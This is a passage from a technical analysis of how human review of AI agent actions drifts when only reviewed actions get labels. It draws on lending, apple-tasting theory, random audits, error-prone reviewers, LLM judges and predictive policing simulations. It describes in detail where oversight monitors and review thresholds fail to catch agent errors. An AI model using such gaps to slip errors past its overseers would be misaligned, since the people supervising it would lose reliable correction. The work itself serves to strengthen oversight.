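Longer tests help, but repeating them reduces the benefit. Fifty clean reviews rule out only error rates above 5.8% at 95% confidence. To rule out rates above 1%, the operator needs 299 clean reviews in a row. A band with 4% errors would almost never pass such a test. A band with 1.5% errors would pass about 1.1% of the time, but with monthly tests, its chance of passing at least once is 12% within a year and 48% within five years.

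The operator can limit the total risk of a wrongful release by making each test longer than the last. If the first requires 50 clean reviews, the second 100, the third 150 and so on, the chance that the 4% band ever passes is about 15%, however many tests it takes. This does not help with a band that the operator has already released.

#### Why the mistakes go one way

As the first section described, a later test can correct the mistake of keeping a safe band under review. But nobody checks a band after its release, so no new labels can correct an estimate that was too lenient. Wrongful releases therefore accumulate, even if the operator's estimates are right on average when it makes them.

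The direction of drift depends on which decision reveals the outcome. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a low-compute predictor estimates how useful a proposed step, such as a tool call, would be. A model that uses more compute then carries out only the steps that score above a threshold, and the system updates the predictor with the results. As in lending, an outcome appears only when a step goes ahead, so the predictor can keep undervaluing a useful kind of step. The system also refits the predictor using a small audit sample of rejected steps.

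#### Proposals to learn from past approvals

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) suggests a similar release rule, in which a system tracks which kinds of action users approve or reject and considers automatic approval for a kind that they always approve. This would save the attention users waste on repeatedly confirming the same harmless command. But a user's approval is a weaker label than a finding that the action was correct, because users miss some errors. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, the band with a 4% error rate appears to have a rate of 2.8%. Its chance of passing one 50-review test rises from 13% to 24%, and its chance of passing within a year rises from 81% to 96%.

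Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time and warns about small samples. She discusses one practitioner's proposal to promote a class once people approve roughly 95% of its actions without changes. If the true approval rate for a class is 90%, a sample of 20 actions would still reach 95% by luck 39% of the time, and a sample of 100 about 6% of the time. Repeated attempts would raise both probabilities, as they do with the monthly tests.

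*Soei* (2026) proposes a framework for recording the evidence behind coding agents' work, in which an agent can lose autonomy as well as gain it. The levels of autonomy run from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. An agent automatically drops a level if its results on replayed tests, or evidence from live use, get worse than a set limit. Replayed tests produce labels even when nobody reviews the agent's live actions, so they can reverse a wrongful promotion, but only for the kinds of errors that the tests contain.

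### A change below the threshold

A release that is correct at first can become wrong later. In the first section's example, 2,000 of the agent's 10,000 actions are reviewed, and the rest contain 160 missed errors. Suppose the operator once checked everything, knows about the missed errors, and has decided they are tolerable.

The supplier then replaces the underlying model. With the new version, the error rate falls from 10% to 8% on the difficult actions that score above the threshold, but rises from 2% to 4% on routine actions.

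| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found in review | 200 | 160 |
| Errors missed | 160 | 320 |
| All errors | 360 | 480 |

The reviewers report a fifth fewer errors, but the agent makes a third more. An operator who responds to the report by raising the threshold will auto-approve more actions from an agent that has become less reliable. The estimate for routine actions was once right, but it went out of date while no one was checking those actions. No one counted unchecked actions as clean or was misled by a lucky run. A new kind of task could have the same effect even if the model stayed the same.

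Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish updating on data from the latest policy alone from pooling data from all earlier policies as well. Pooling protects an operator who once reviewed everything, because the early labels still cover the low-scoring actions. After the change of model, though, those labels describe an agent that is no longer running, and they outnumber any labels the operator could collect on the new one. They therefore give the operator wrong information about routine actions, but discarding them would leave no information at all.

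Jarmak concludes that a track record applies to only one version and configuration of an agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* likewise calls for a new evaluation after any material change to the model or its tools. The procedure of Chatrath and colleagues has the same limit, since their evidence supports a frozen threshold only for the agent and the kind of cases they tested. Re-evaluation works when somebody announces the change, but if users gradually start giving the agent different work, nothing may prompt an operator to repeat the test.

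### What has been proved about selected labels

The examples assume that the operator has particular habits. Two sets of theorems show that retraining on selected labels can fail in more general settings.

#### Rules that look equally good in the data

Kilbertus and colleagues' results concern a lender, but they apply almost directly to review. In their model, a granted loan earns 1 − *c* if the borrower repays and loses *c* otherwise, and a refusal earns zero. Reviewing an agent's action corresponds to granting a loan, and an error in that action corresponds to repayment. A review that catches an error therefore gains 1 − *c*, a needless review loses *c*, and the best policy reviews every action whose chance of error is at least *c*. Missed errors do harm, but the expected loss from all errors before any review is the same under every policy, so the model can leave it out and count only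 what reviews save.

Their first proposition concerns a policy with a hard threshold that auto-approves some actions worth reviewing. They prove that at least one of the rules that score best on that policy's own data is worse than the truly best rule. Two rules that differ only on actions nobody reviewed get the same score on data from reviewed actions, so a rule that leaves the unreviewed actions auto-approved can score as well as one that starts to review them. The operator might still choose the better rule, but can't tell from these data which one it is.

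Starting with a low threshold, so that almost everything is reviewed, leaves fewer unchecked actions that could go wrong at the start. But it provides no way to find out which of those unchecked actions do go wrong. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that in lending, any hard cut-off still excludes some part of the population, and the lender can't learn about that part. A low threshold can also rise, as the examples above show.

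The first section's theorem about an over-strict bank also applies to an operator who reviews too little. In this case, its condition is that updates never bring an auto-approved kind of action back into review. The equivalent condition is hard for lenders to meet, but an operator who releases bands from review and has no procedure for taking them back meets it by design. Once such an operator has released one band that the best policy would review, no amount of further data leads to the best policy.

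The theorem also covers updates that occasionally return auto-approved actions to review. If each update has at most a 1% chance of returning any, the chance that the operator has reached the best policy after ten updates is at most 11%. This bound rises by one percentage point with each further update, so it is uninformative after about a hundred. The theorem therefore proves lock-in only if reversals are impossible, and a delay if they are rare.

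#### A proof with two kinds of case

Valdrighi and colleagues measure how far a model can end up from one trained on full data. The first section described their example in words. The proof is a few lines long and is easy to restate for a review policy.

1. There are two kinds of action, with feature *x* = 1 or *x* = −1. Ten per cent of actions are of the first kind and 90% of the second. Every action is an error.
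2. The model's score is *θx*, where *θ* is a number between 0 and some maximum *B*. Its predicted probability of error is σ(*θx*), where σ is the logistic curve, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).
3. Reviewers check every action with a score of at least 0. For any positive *θ*, this means all the actions with *x* = 1 and none of the others.
4. The operator refits *θ* by minimising the log loss, a standard penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to what actually happened.

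If reviewers saw every action, the average loss would be

0.9 × log(1 + e^*θ*) + 0.1 × log(1 + e^(−*θ*))

The slope of this expression is σ(*θ*) − 0.1. When *θ* is not negative, σ(*θ*) is at least one half, so the slope is positive and the best choice is *θ* = 0.

With labels only from *x* = 1, the average loss is log(1 + e^(−*θ*)). This falls as *θ* rises, so the operator chooses *θ* = *B*. The two answers differ by *B*, the entire range of the parameter. Since *B* can be any positive number, there is no general limit on how wrong the retrained model can be.

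With *B* = 5, the retrained model assigns a 99.3% chance of error to reviewed actions and 0.7% to unreviewed ones, for which it has no data, even though both are always wrong. Its average loss over all actions is about 4.5, compared with 0.69 at *θ* = 0.

The example also has a tipping point, at *θ* = 0. There, every score is zero, reviewers check everything, and refitting leaves *θ* unchanged. If *θ* starts at any positive value, one round of refitting moves it to *B*, where it stays.

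The proposition proves that an error of this size is possible, not that it is likely. If the model had estimated each kind of action separately, the reviewed kinds would not have pushed its estimates for the unreviewed kinds in the wrong direction, but it would still have had no information about them.

Valdrighi and colleagues also propose a way to limit the damage without new labels. The operator states a range for the error rate among unreviewed actions and trains against the worst case in that range. For a standard linear model, they prove that the distance between one such update and the full-data update is at most proportional to the share of unreviewed actions multiplied by the width of the stated range. In a simulated lending market, the method came close to retraining with complete labels.

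If an operator reviews 20% of actions and is sure that the error rate below the threshold is between 0% and 10%, the product is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. If the operator cannot rule out any error rate, the product is 0.8. With the 0% to 10% range, cutting review to 2% raises the product only to 0.098. So this guarantee depends more on how much the operator knows about the unreviewed actions than on how many actions are reviewed, and the operator cannot get that knowledge from the theorem.

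### When learning without exploration is enough

Learners that never explore often do well, which is a serious objection to treating drift as the normal case. A greedy learner always makes the decision that looks best on its current estimates. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) proves that greedy learning can match the best possible rate of learning if the cases are varied enough.

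In the paper's set-up, the learner sees a case's features, chooses one of two options, and observes only that option's reward. Each option's expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, whose weights the learner doesn't know. The learner estimates the weights from past cases and picks the option with the higher predicted reward. Regret is the reward lost compared with someone who knew the weights from the start. Under the paper's conditions, this greedy learner's total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases, and no method can make it grow more slowly.

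The crucial condition is covariate diversity, which means that the cases on either side of any plane through the origin of the feature space must vary in every direction. This guarantees that, whatever the learner's current estimates, each option looks better for some minimum proportion of new cases, so the learner keeps trying every option without deliberately exploring.

Something similar can happen with agent actions. Suppose an operator's model underestimates the risk of database commands, so most of them go through unreviewed. Some will still score above the threshold because of other warning signs, such as access to a live system. Reviewers find errors in those, and the refitted model raises its risk estimate for all database commands. This correction works if risks combine roughly as the model assumes. If database commands are dangerous for a reason that arises only when other warning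 signs are absent, reviewing the ones with warning signs will not reveal it.

There is also evidence that greedy learning generally does well where the theorem doesn't apply. Bastani and colleagues cite tests by Bietti and colleagues on 524 public datasets, in which it beat a wide range of other methods on more than 400. But they also cite work on pricing that shows the kind of failure that concerns an operator, in which a greedy seller can get stuck at a poor price that generates no useful information.

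#### The baseline problem

Covariate diversity rules out models with an intercept, the constant term that sets the baseline before any features are considered. The intercept acts as a feature that equals 1 in every case, so a plane can have all the cases on one side, and the condition fails.

For a review policy, the intercept is the agent's baseline risk, and almost any realistic model needs an intercept. If the estimated baseline falls low enough, no combination of features will lift an action over the review threshold. The policy then auto-approves every action, and it won't return to reviewing actions however varied they are.

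Greedy learning sometimes succeeds even without covariate diversity. Bastani and colleagues prove a lower limit on its chance of success. This limit rises with less noise, more initial data and larger differences between the options. Greedy learning usually fails because it drops a good option early and never tries it again. They therefore propose Greedy-First, which starts greedily, checks whether each option is still receiving enough varied cases, and switches to deliberate exploration if not. An operator can do part of that check without new labels, because the log contains the features of auto-approved actions. It would show which kinds of action no longer come up for review.

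#### Errors that surface by themselves

The theorem has another requirement that matters more for agents: both options must reveal their outcome, and auto-approval often doesn't.

Some errors do come to light without review, because a build fails or a user undoes a change. Return to the uninformative score and the 2% error rate, and suppose that a fraction *q* of missed errors surface in the same round. The operator adds them to the errors found in review. Known errors are then

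2% × (*r* + *q*(1 − *r*))

and the tipping point is at a review share of (0.75 − *q*)/(1 − *q*). If a quarter of missed errors surface, it falls from 75% to 67%. If half surface, it falls to 50%, and an operator who starts at 60% now goes up instead of down. If more than three-quarters surface, there is no tipping point, and the operator raises review from any starting share.

A one-round delay in discovering missed errors can reverse the direction of the drift. Suppose half the missed errors surface, but one round late. The operator who starts by reviewing 60% at first sees only the 1.2% found in review and cuts review to 48%. In the next round, reviewers find 0.96%, and late discoveries from the first round add 0.40%. The total of 1.36% is still below the tolerance, so the operator cuts review again. Known errors then fall towards 1% as review approaches zero.

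The operator must also trace a problem discovered late to the action that caused it, and count it against the policy. Jarmak similarly advises that rising approvals are not a reason to promote an agent if people are also undoing more of its actions.

Greedy learning is therefore most defensible for actions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to trace, such as edits that a thorough test suite checks within minutes. It is least defensible for actions whose mistakes can stay hidden, such as weakening a security setting or putting a wrong figure in a report that nobody recalculates. An agent may well make both kinds of mistake, and then the average *q* is misleading. If *q* is 90% for failed builds and zero for security mistakes, an operator who pools them will see a steady stream of reported errors, all about builds. The security mistakes will be labeled only if the actions score above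 the threshold or someone deliberately checks auto-approved actions.

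## Theory: how random audits reverse the drift, and what they cost

An operator who checks a random sample of auto-approved actions can estimate missed errors directly, and this estimate is enough to make a runaway review threshold settle. In the first example of the previous section, 2% of an agent's actions were errors, the risk score was uninformative, and the operator raised or lowered the review share by a fifth after each round. The only change needed is to base those adjustments on the estimate of missed errors.

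### From tipping point to resting point

The operator in that example cut review whenever found errors were below 1.5% of all actions. Suppose the operator instead sets a ceiling for missed errors of 0.5% of all actions. The operator raises the review share by a fifth when the audits show missed errors above the ceiling, and cuts it by a fifth when they show missed errors below the ceiling. Assume for now that the audits measure missed errors exactly.

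| Review share | Found errors | Move if guided by found errors | Missed errors | Move if guided by missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2% | cut | 0.8% | raise |
| 75% | 1.5% | hold | 0.5% | hold |
| 90% | 1.8% | raise | 0.2% | cut |

Both rules leave a review share of 75% unchanged, because found and missed errors always add up to 2%, as do the two limits. On either side of 75%, the rules move the share in opposite directions. When the operator reviews less, found errors fall and missed errors rise. An operator who takes a low figure for found errors as good news therefore cuts review again, while one who uses audits to track missed errors reverses the cut, which breaks the loop.

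The review share goes from 60% to 72%, then 86.4%, then back to 69.1%. It keeps moving between 60% and 90% because steps of a fifth are too large for it to settle at 75%. Steps of 5% would keep it between about 71% and 79%.

The level at which the review share settles also depends on the agent's true error rate. If that rate rises to 3%, the review share settles around 83%, and if it falls to 1%, around 50%. At 0.5% or below, review shrinks towards zero, but the audits continue and would show if the agent later got worse. In the earlier example where a supplier replaced the model, reviewers reported fewer errors while missed errors doubled. An operator who audited one in twenty of the 8,000 auto-approved actions would have found about 16 errors, up from about 8 before the replacement.

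With the better risk score from the previous section and a 0.5% ceiling on missed errors, audits make the review rate settle at 23.7%. Without audits, that rate was the tipping point, and an operator who started at 60% ended up reviewing everything. With audits, the same operator learns that the missed-error rate is only 0.19% and reduces the review rate to about 24%. Audits can therefore prevent too much review as well as too little.

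### How many audits an estimate needs

Real audits measure missed errors with a lot of noise. Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 actions a month, the operator reviews 60%, and reviewers audit 5% of the 4,000 auto-approved actions. That makes 200 audits, which turn up about 4 errors. The estimated error rate among auto-approved actions is 4/200, or 2%, and since those are 40% of all actions, missed errors come to 0.8%. The standard error is

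0.4 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 200) ≈ 0.4 percentage points

Half of the estimate could be due to chance. Each audited error adds 0.2 points to the estimate, so the operator would raise review after three errors and cut it after two. With a true rate of 2%, the operator would see two errors or fewer in 24% of months and cut review when it should increase.

Pooling six months gives 1,200 audits with about 24 errors, which lowers the standard error to 0.16 points and the chance of a mistaken cut to about 2%. The operator should pool the error rate among audited actions and multiply it by the current auto-approved share, so that past changes in the review share don't distort the result. If the score is informative, even this is safe only while the threshold stays fixed, because a new threshold changes which actions the operator auto-approves. Pooling also delays the response to a new model, since five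 of the six months of audits may come from the old one.

These 200 audits add only about 3% to the operator's existing 6,000 reviews. The proportional increase is larger when review is rare. An operator who reviews 2% of actions and audits 5% of the rest checks 6.9% in total, more than three times as many as without audits. Wang and colleagues accept a similar overhead in their proposal for screening an agent's steps, where exploration reduces the computing time that the screen saves.

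Precision depends on the number of audits and hardly at all on the total number of actions, so a fixed percentage is a poor guide to how much to audit. To reach the same precision, an agent with a million auto-approved actions a month needs about 1,200 audits, or roughly one in 800, while a small operator with 400 auto-approved actions a month would have to check every action for three months.

#### When the audits find nothing

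If *n* audits find no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result called the rule of three. The bound is the error rate *p* at which *n* audits would all be clean only 5% of the time. The chance of *n* clean audits is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*), and that equals 0.05 when *np* is about 3.

Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes 300 clean audits, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes 3,000. At 200 audits a month, that is six weeks and fifteen months. The bound applies to auto-approved actions. If these make up 40% of all actions, limiting their errors to 0.5% of all actions means limiting their own error rate to 1.25%, which takes 240 clean audits to confirm. But an agent well under that limit can still fail the test. If 0.5% of its auto-approved actions are errors, it has only a 30% chance of 240 clean audits in a row.

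### Reopening a released group

The previous section described an operator who released a band of actions from review after 50 clean reviews. A band with a 4% error rate had an 81% chance of being released within a year, and released bands never returned to review. In this section, reviewers also audit 50 actions a month from every released band, and a single error returns the band to full review.

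Each month, the audits have a 1 − 0.96^50, or 87%, chance of exposing the 4% band. If the reopened band then goes through the release test again, its status each month depends only on the previous month's 50 checks, and in the long run it is out of review in 13% of months. An operator with 20 such bands would have two or three wrongly released at any time. Without audits, about 16 would be wrongly released by the end of the first year.

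This trigger often sends good bands back to review. A band with a 0.5% error rate has a 22% chance of producing at least one error in a month's 50 audits, and a 95% chance of going back to review at least once in a year. If the operator waits for two errors in a month, the good band goes back in only 2.6% of months, but the 4% band has a 60% chance of being caught each month and a 94% chance within three months. The better choice depends on how much damage the 4% band's errors can do in the extra weeks, compared with the work of reviewing a safe band for a month.

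### How much exploration theory requires

Learning theorists have studied how little checking a learner needs to find the right rule. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long defined a problem in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (1992) in which a learner accepts or rejects each case and gets feedback only when it accepts, and they treated it at greater length in *Apple Tasting* (2000). *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) describes a version that resembles auto-approval, in which the player tastes each apple before discarding it but sends the others to market untasted and gets no feedback on them.

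Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) restate and prove the main bound in a later paper also called *Apple Tasting*. In the review setting, a needless review and a missed error each count as one mistake, and some fixed rule determines which actions are errors. The bound applies to a learner that would make at most *M*₊ needless reviews and *M*₋ missed errors if it saw every label. Over *T* actions, the operator reviews every action the learner recommends for review and checks each action it recommends for approval with probability *p*. The learner updates on the labels from both the recommended reviews and the random checks.

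1. The learner itself causes at most *M*₊ needless reviews.
2. The random checks add at most *pT* more.
3. When the learner wrongly recommends approval, a random check catches the error with probability *p* and corrects the learner. The learner needs at most *M*₋ such corrections, and on average fewer than 1/*p* errors slip through before each one. Missed errors therefore total less than *M*₋/*p*.

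The sum *pT* + *M*₋/*p* is smallest when *p* = √(*M*₋/*T*), and the expected number of mistakes is then at most

*M*₊ + 2√(*T* × *M*₋)

If *M*₋ is 4 and *T* is 10,000, the operator should check a random 2% of the actions that the learner would approve, and the bound is 400 mistakes plus *M*₊. If *T* is a million, the checking rate falls to 0.2%. The 400 in the bound rises to 4,000, but this is only 0.4% of all actions, down from 4%. The number of random checks grows from 200 to 2,000.

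The calculation assumes that a missed error does as much harm as a needless review. If a missed error does *k* times as much harm, the same minimisation gives *p* = √(*k* × *M*₋/*T*). With *k* = 100, the audit rate over 10,000 actions rises from 2% to 20%.

#### Why the square root is hard to avoid

Suppose one kind of action is always an error, all other kinds are always safe, and the number of possible kinds is unlimited. A learner that saw every label would make one mistake. An argument adapted from Raman and colleagues' proof shows that the task is much harder without labels for approved actions.

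Suppose 10,000 actions arrive in 100 blocks of 100 identical actions, with a new kind in each block. If the operator is likely to check at least one action in a block, that block is safe, so the check is wasted. If the operator is more likely to check none, that block contains the dangerous kind, so about 100 errors go through. Whatever the operator's strategy, one such sequence leads to at least 50 expected mistakes. This minimum grows with the square root of the number of actions, *T*.

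The reverse problem, in which every kind of action is an error except one, is easy. An operator who starts by reviewing everything makes at most one mistake, because a needless review reveals the exception. Raman and colleagues prove that every noise-free problem falls into one of three groups, in which the number of unavoidable mistakes stays constant, grows like √*T*, or grows in proportion to *T*. The √*T* group does not exist when labels are complete.

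The first group covers problems where the operator has a finite list of candidate rules and knows that one is correct. The operator reviews an action unless every rule still on the list classifies it as safe. This misses no errors, and each needless review removes at least one rule, so a list of 100 rules leads to at most 99 needless reviews. Random audits are unnecessary here, but the guarantee fails if the correct rule is not on the list or if labels contain mistakes.

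#### Noisy labels, fixed schedules and a choice of order

For noisy labels, Raman and colleagues give an algorithm that takes a weighted vote among *N* candidate rules. It checks each action with a probability that depends on the vote but never falls below √(ln *N* / 2*T*), and it weights each observed loss by the inverse of that probability. In expectation, it makes at most 3√(*T* × ln *N*) more mistakes than the best candidate rule.

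For 100 rules and 10,000 actions, the floor is 1.5% and the bound is 644 extra mistakes. This bound isn't useful in practice for an agent with a 2% error rate, since approving everything would cause only 200 mistakes. Over a million actions, the bound is 6,438 extra mistakes, or 0.64% of actions, compared with 20,000 mistakes from approving everything. The theory allows for the worst possible sequence of cases, so it is more useful for deciding how checking should grow with volume than for setting a monthly audit budget. For the same reason, it doesn't contradict Bastani and colleagues' result that greedy learning works when cases are varied enough.

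The checks can also follow a deterministic schedule. For one simple class of problems, Raman and colleagues count how often the operator has ignored each candidate rule's warnings and, once the count reaches √*T*, check the next case that rule flags. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, extend deterministic learning to every problem learnable with random checks, as long as the labels contain no noise. Their bound is on the order of √(*L* × *T* × log *T*), where *L*, the Littlestone dimension, is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on a learner that sees every label. Such schedules are enough for learning a rule, but the sample-size calculations above rely on random selection.

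An operator with a backlog of actions can also choose the order in which to examine them. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, compare this to a customer who picks which apple to buy, while earlier work assumed that an adversary chose each one. Without label noise, choosing the order adds a further group of problems in which mistakes grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases. But mistakes still grow roughly like the square root of that number when the operator is looking for a single dangerous kind of action. With noisy labels, mistakes always grow at least that fast.

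### Which actions to audit, and how to use the labels

Auditing mostly the actions that score just below the threshold can miss some of the model errors that audits are also meant to find. Those actions have the highest predicted risk among the ones the model lets through, but a new kind of mistake may get a very low score because the model has never learned to recognize it.

Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 auto-approved actions score just below the threshold and contain 10 errors, while the other 3,000 have very low scores and contain 70. If all 200 audits go to the first group, they will find about 2 errors. An operator who applied that 1% rate to every auto-approved action would estimate 40 errors, but there are actually 80. Reweighting the audits cannot correct this estimate, because none of them covered the second group.

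The operator could instead audit 150 actions from the first group and 50 from the second. Weighting the errors found by 1,000/150 and 3,000/50 gives the right total on average, but with a standard error of 65 errors, compared with 40 for an equal 5% rate in both groups. The audit rate can vary with the score as long as it never falls below a set minimum, but here varying it this way makes the estimate of missed errors less precise. If extra audits near the threshold are useful for another purpose, the operator can add them to the uniform sample.

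The floor must also hold over time. If the operator reduces audits after each clean month, a run of clean months can eventually end them, and then nothing would reveal a mistake. The apple-tasting bounds allow a lower audit rate when the operator plans for more actions, but never zero.

When the operator refits the model on audited actions, the inverse-probability weights from the first section also apply to the training loss. In the monthly example, each audited action counts 20 times. Without weights, the audits would supply only 3% of the labels, although they represent 40% of the actions. The operator has to record the audit probability in effect when each label was collected, because the label's weight depends on that probability even if the audit rate later changes.

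The weights make training noisier, since one audited error counts as much as 20 reviewed ones. A standard rule of thumb for the effective number of labels divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. By that rule, the 6,200 weighted labels estimate an overall average about as precisely as 1,160 equally weighted ones. Weighting is worth the added noise mainly when the model may have the wrong shape, like the bank's curve in the first section.

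Inventing the probabilities can make the problem worse. In the lending simulation described at the end of this section, Valdrighi and colleagues tested a doubly robust estimator, which combines a model's predictions with inverse-probability weights. The lender accepted everyone above a cut-off and nobody below it, so the true chance of observing a label was always one or zero. To run the estimator, they replaced that chance with the model's predicted repayment probability, and repeated retraining then diverged.

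### Where audits fall short

#### Rare and irreversible harm

Suppose one auto-approved action in 100,000 would delete a company's data. At 4,000 auto-approved actions a month, one would occur about every two years. A 5% audit would select one about every 42 years. To rule out a higher rate by the rule of three, the operator would need 300,000 audits that found no such action, which would take 125 years at 200 audits a month.

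An audit after the action also comes too late to prevent the deletion. Auditing before actions take effect would prevent the harm, but only for the one action in twenty that is selected. Random audits therefore can't justify auto-approving actions that could do catastrophic damage. The operator can require review for all actions of those types, whatever their score, or make them reversible.

#### Outcomes that arrive late

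Some actions look correct at the audit and turn out to be wrong months later. The operator can wait before recording the label, but then the review share responds to old conditions. In the audited model with steps of 20%, a delay of three rounds makes the review share swing between about 33% and 100% instead of between 60% and 90%, because the operator keeps raising review after it has passed 75% and later keeps cutting it for too long. Smaller steps of 5% keep the share between about 61% and 91% even with this delay.

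#### Reviewers who miss errors

If auditors catch only a fraction *d* of the errors they examine and raise no false alarms, then

observed error rate = true error rate × *d*

When reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see (*d* = 70%), 300 clean audits rule out error rates above about 1.4%, rather than 1%. In the audited model, the review share settles at 64% instead of 75%. The operator believes that missed errors are at the 0.5% ceiling, but they are 0.71% of all actions, and errors that get past the reviewers in ordinary review add another 0.39%. The resulting policy is too lax but stable. With the same reviewers, an operator guided by found errors would drift to no review at all.

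False alarms distort the estimate in the other direction. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, give the general formula in a report on customer-facing agents at Meta:

observed rate = false-alarm rate + (*d* − false-alarm rate) × true rate

If reviewers catch 70% of errors and wrongly flag 2% of correct actions, a true error rate of 2% appears as 3.4%, and a perfect agent appears to have a 2% error rate. The operator can solve the formula for the true rate, but the false alarms add noise, and dividing by *d* minus the false-alarm rate (0.68 here) magnifies it. For the same precision, the operator needs about three and a half times as many audits as with perfect reviewers.

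Luo and Gao's measurements suggest that 0.68 would be a good result. In their final reported audit, people working with an automated judge achieved a difference of 0.61 when looking for failures of the agent's own capability and 0.55 when looking for missing business information. Investigating poor results raised the share of failures caught from 58% to 80% for one product and from 24% to 81% for another. These figures come from one company and from cases already flagged as problems, so they aren't typical rates, but they show that reviewers can miss three in four failures before anyone measures how many they catch.

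Automated auditors need the same test. A panel of language-model judges had been in production at Meta for over a year when Luo and Gao first audited it against independently reviewed labels. For capability failures, the audit gave a difference of −0.02, which is no better than chance. The figure rose to 0.55 after repeated revisions, but the study had no control group to show which changes were responsible.

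Luo and Gao track reviewers' performance by secretly inserting cases with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work, much like the planted errors in the previous section. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, the operator knows *d* to within about 9 percentage points. That estimate is valid only if real errors are as easy to notice as planted ones. Luo and Gao also have people label each case before seeing the automated verdict, so that it can't influence them. Knowing that the system has already approved an action could influence an auditor in the same way.

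### Assuming the worst about unseen labels

An operator who can't audit could instead use the worst-case training from the previous section, which Valdrighi and colleagues call Robust Repeated Risk Minimization (Robust RRM).

Retraining takes place in three steps.

1. For every unlabelled case, the operator states a lower and an upper limit on the probability of a positive label, which for a review policy means an error.
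2. The expected loss on a case is a straight-line function of that probability, so the worst value lies at one of the two limits. Robust RRM uses a smooth formula that is always at least as large as this worst value.
3. The operator fits the model to the ordinary loss on labelled cases and the worst-case loss on the others, and repeats the procedure after the next round of decisions.

Besides the guarantee for a single update, which the previous section gave, Valdrighi and colleagues bound the error over many rounds. Suppose that retraining with complete labels would bring the model closer to a stable solution each round, multiplying the remaining distance by some factor *η* below 1. If each robust update differs from the complete-label update by at most *κ*, then

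next distance ≤ *η* × current distance + *κ*

Repeating this eventually keeps the model within *κ*/(1 − *η*) of the stable solution. If *η* is one half, that distance is 2*κ*. The model may keep moving within it.

The operator can narrow the limits by assuming that similar cases have similar risks. Suppose actions at the threshold have a 10% error rate, and the rate changes by at most 5 points for each 0.1 of score. At 0.1 below the threshold, the rate must lie between 5% and 15%. At 0.4 below, it could be anything from 0% to 30%, so the limits are widest for the actions with the lowest predicted risk.

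#### The lending experiment

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulated credit market based on FICO data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. A logistic regression accepted applicants whose estimated chance of repayment was at least 50%. Each decision then changed credit scores, and the simulation penalized the lender if the average scores of Black and white applicants differed. The comparison methods included retraining with every label, retraining on accepted applicants only, and pooling the labels from the last three rounds.

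Robust RRM nearly matched the loss of the lender with complete labels and came closer to its stable model than any other method. The average gap between the limits for refused applicants quickly fell to about 10 percentage points and ended at 8. Pooling three rounds did almost no better than using accepted applicants from the latest round, because much the same people lacked labels in earlier rounds. When decisions affected credit scores more strongly, a method that fills in missing labels with the model's own predictions also matched the loss of complete-label retraining, though its model was further from the stable one. Loss alone therefore doesn't show that worst-case training was necessary.

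These results assume that the lender knows how fast repayment chances can change between similar applicants. The correct value in the simulation was 0.15, and setting it 50% too high or too low barely changed the loss. Underestimates brought the model closer to the stable solution, but the guarantee no longer holds for them because the true repayment chance may fall outside the limits.

Valdrighi and colleagues point out that a lender with a hard cut-off can't learn this constant from its own records. They suggest asking experts for a cautious value or accepting some applicants at random. In their test of random acceptance, a formula designed to err on the high side put the constant at 0.457 with 200 applicants, 0.287 with 2,000 and 0.207 with 10,000. Using 0.287 added only 0.001 to the loss but increased the distance to the stable model from 0.212 to 0.363.

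The worst-case method therefore needs random checks too, unless experts can supply the constant. An operator who mainly wants to know the rate of missed errors could measure it directly with 2,000 random audits of auto-approved actions. If the true rate were 2%, the standard error would be 0.3 percentage points, with no assumption about how risk changes with the score. The worst-case method is more useful when the operator already has a trustworthy limit on the unseen risk and needs to retrain before enough audits have come in.

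## Simulations of patrols and recommender systems

The urn model allocates patrols by counting past incidents, while commercial forecasting programs use more complex methods. One of the best-known programs is PredPol, which police in Los Angeles and other American cities have used. Its developers published their algorithm, so other researchers could run it on simulated cities where they knew, or could estimate, the true amount of crime in each place.

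The algorithm borrows from earthquake research. It divides a city into small squares and calculates a predicted crime rate for each square every day:

predicted rate = *μ* + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of *θω* × e^(−*ω* × days since the crime)

The background rate, *μ*, is the square's long-run level of crime. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the risk of more, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. Each crime sets off *θ* further crimes on average, and *ω* determines how quickly the extra risk fades. Police patrol the squares with the highest predicted rates. Since the formula uses only recorded crimes, a square with no crime looks the same as one where crimes went unrecorded.

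### Oakland's drug records

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran the published algorithm on drug crimes recorded by the police in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent estimate of drug use. They explained in The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race* that such estimates are harder to find for property or violent crime. They built a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents with the city's demographic make-up, and used a 2011 national survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each square.

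Estimated drug use was spread across the city roughly in line with population. But police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, as in the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then used the published algorithm to make a forecast for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar across these groups. As The Markup (2021) points out, the study did not use predictions that PredPol had issued to police.

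The twofold difference came from records that were already lopsided, not from feedback. The algorithm's choices did not affect the records used for later forecasts, which were the real records of 2011.

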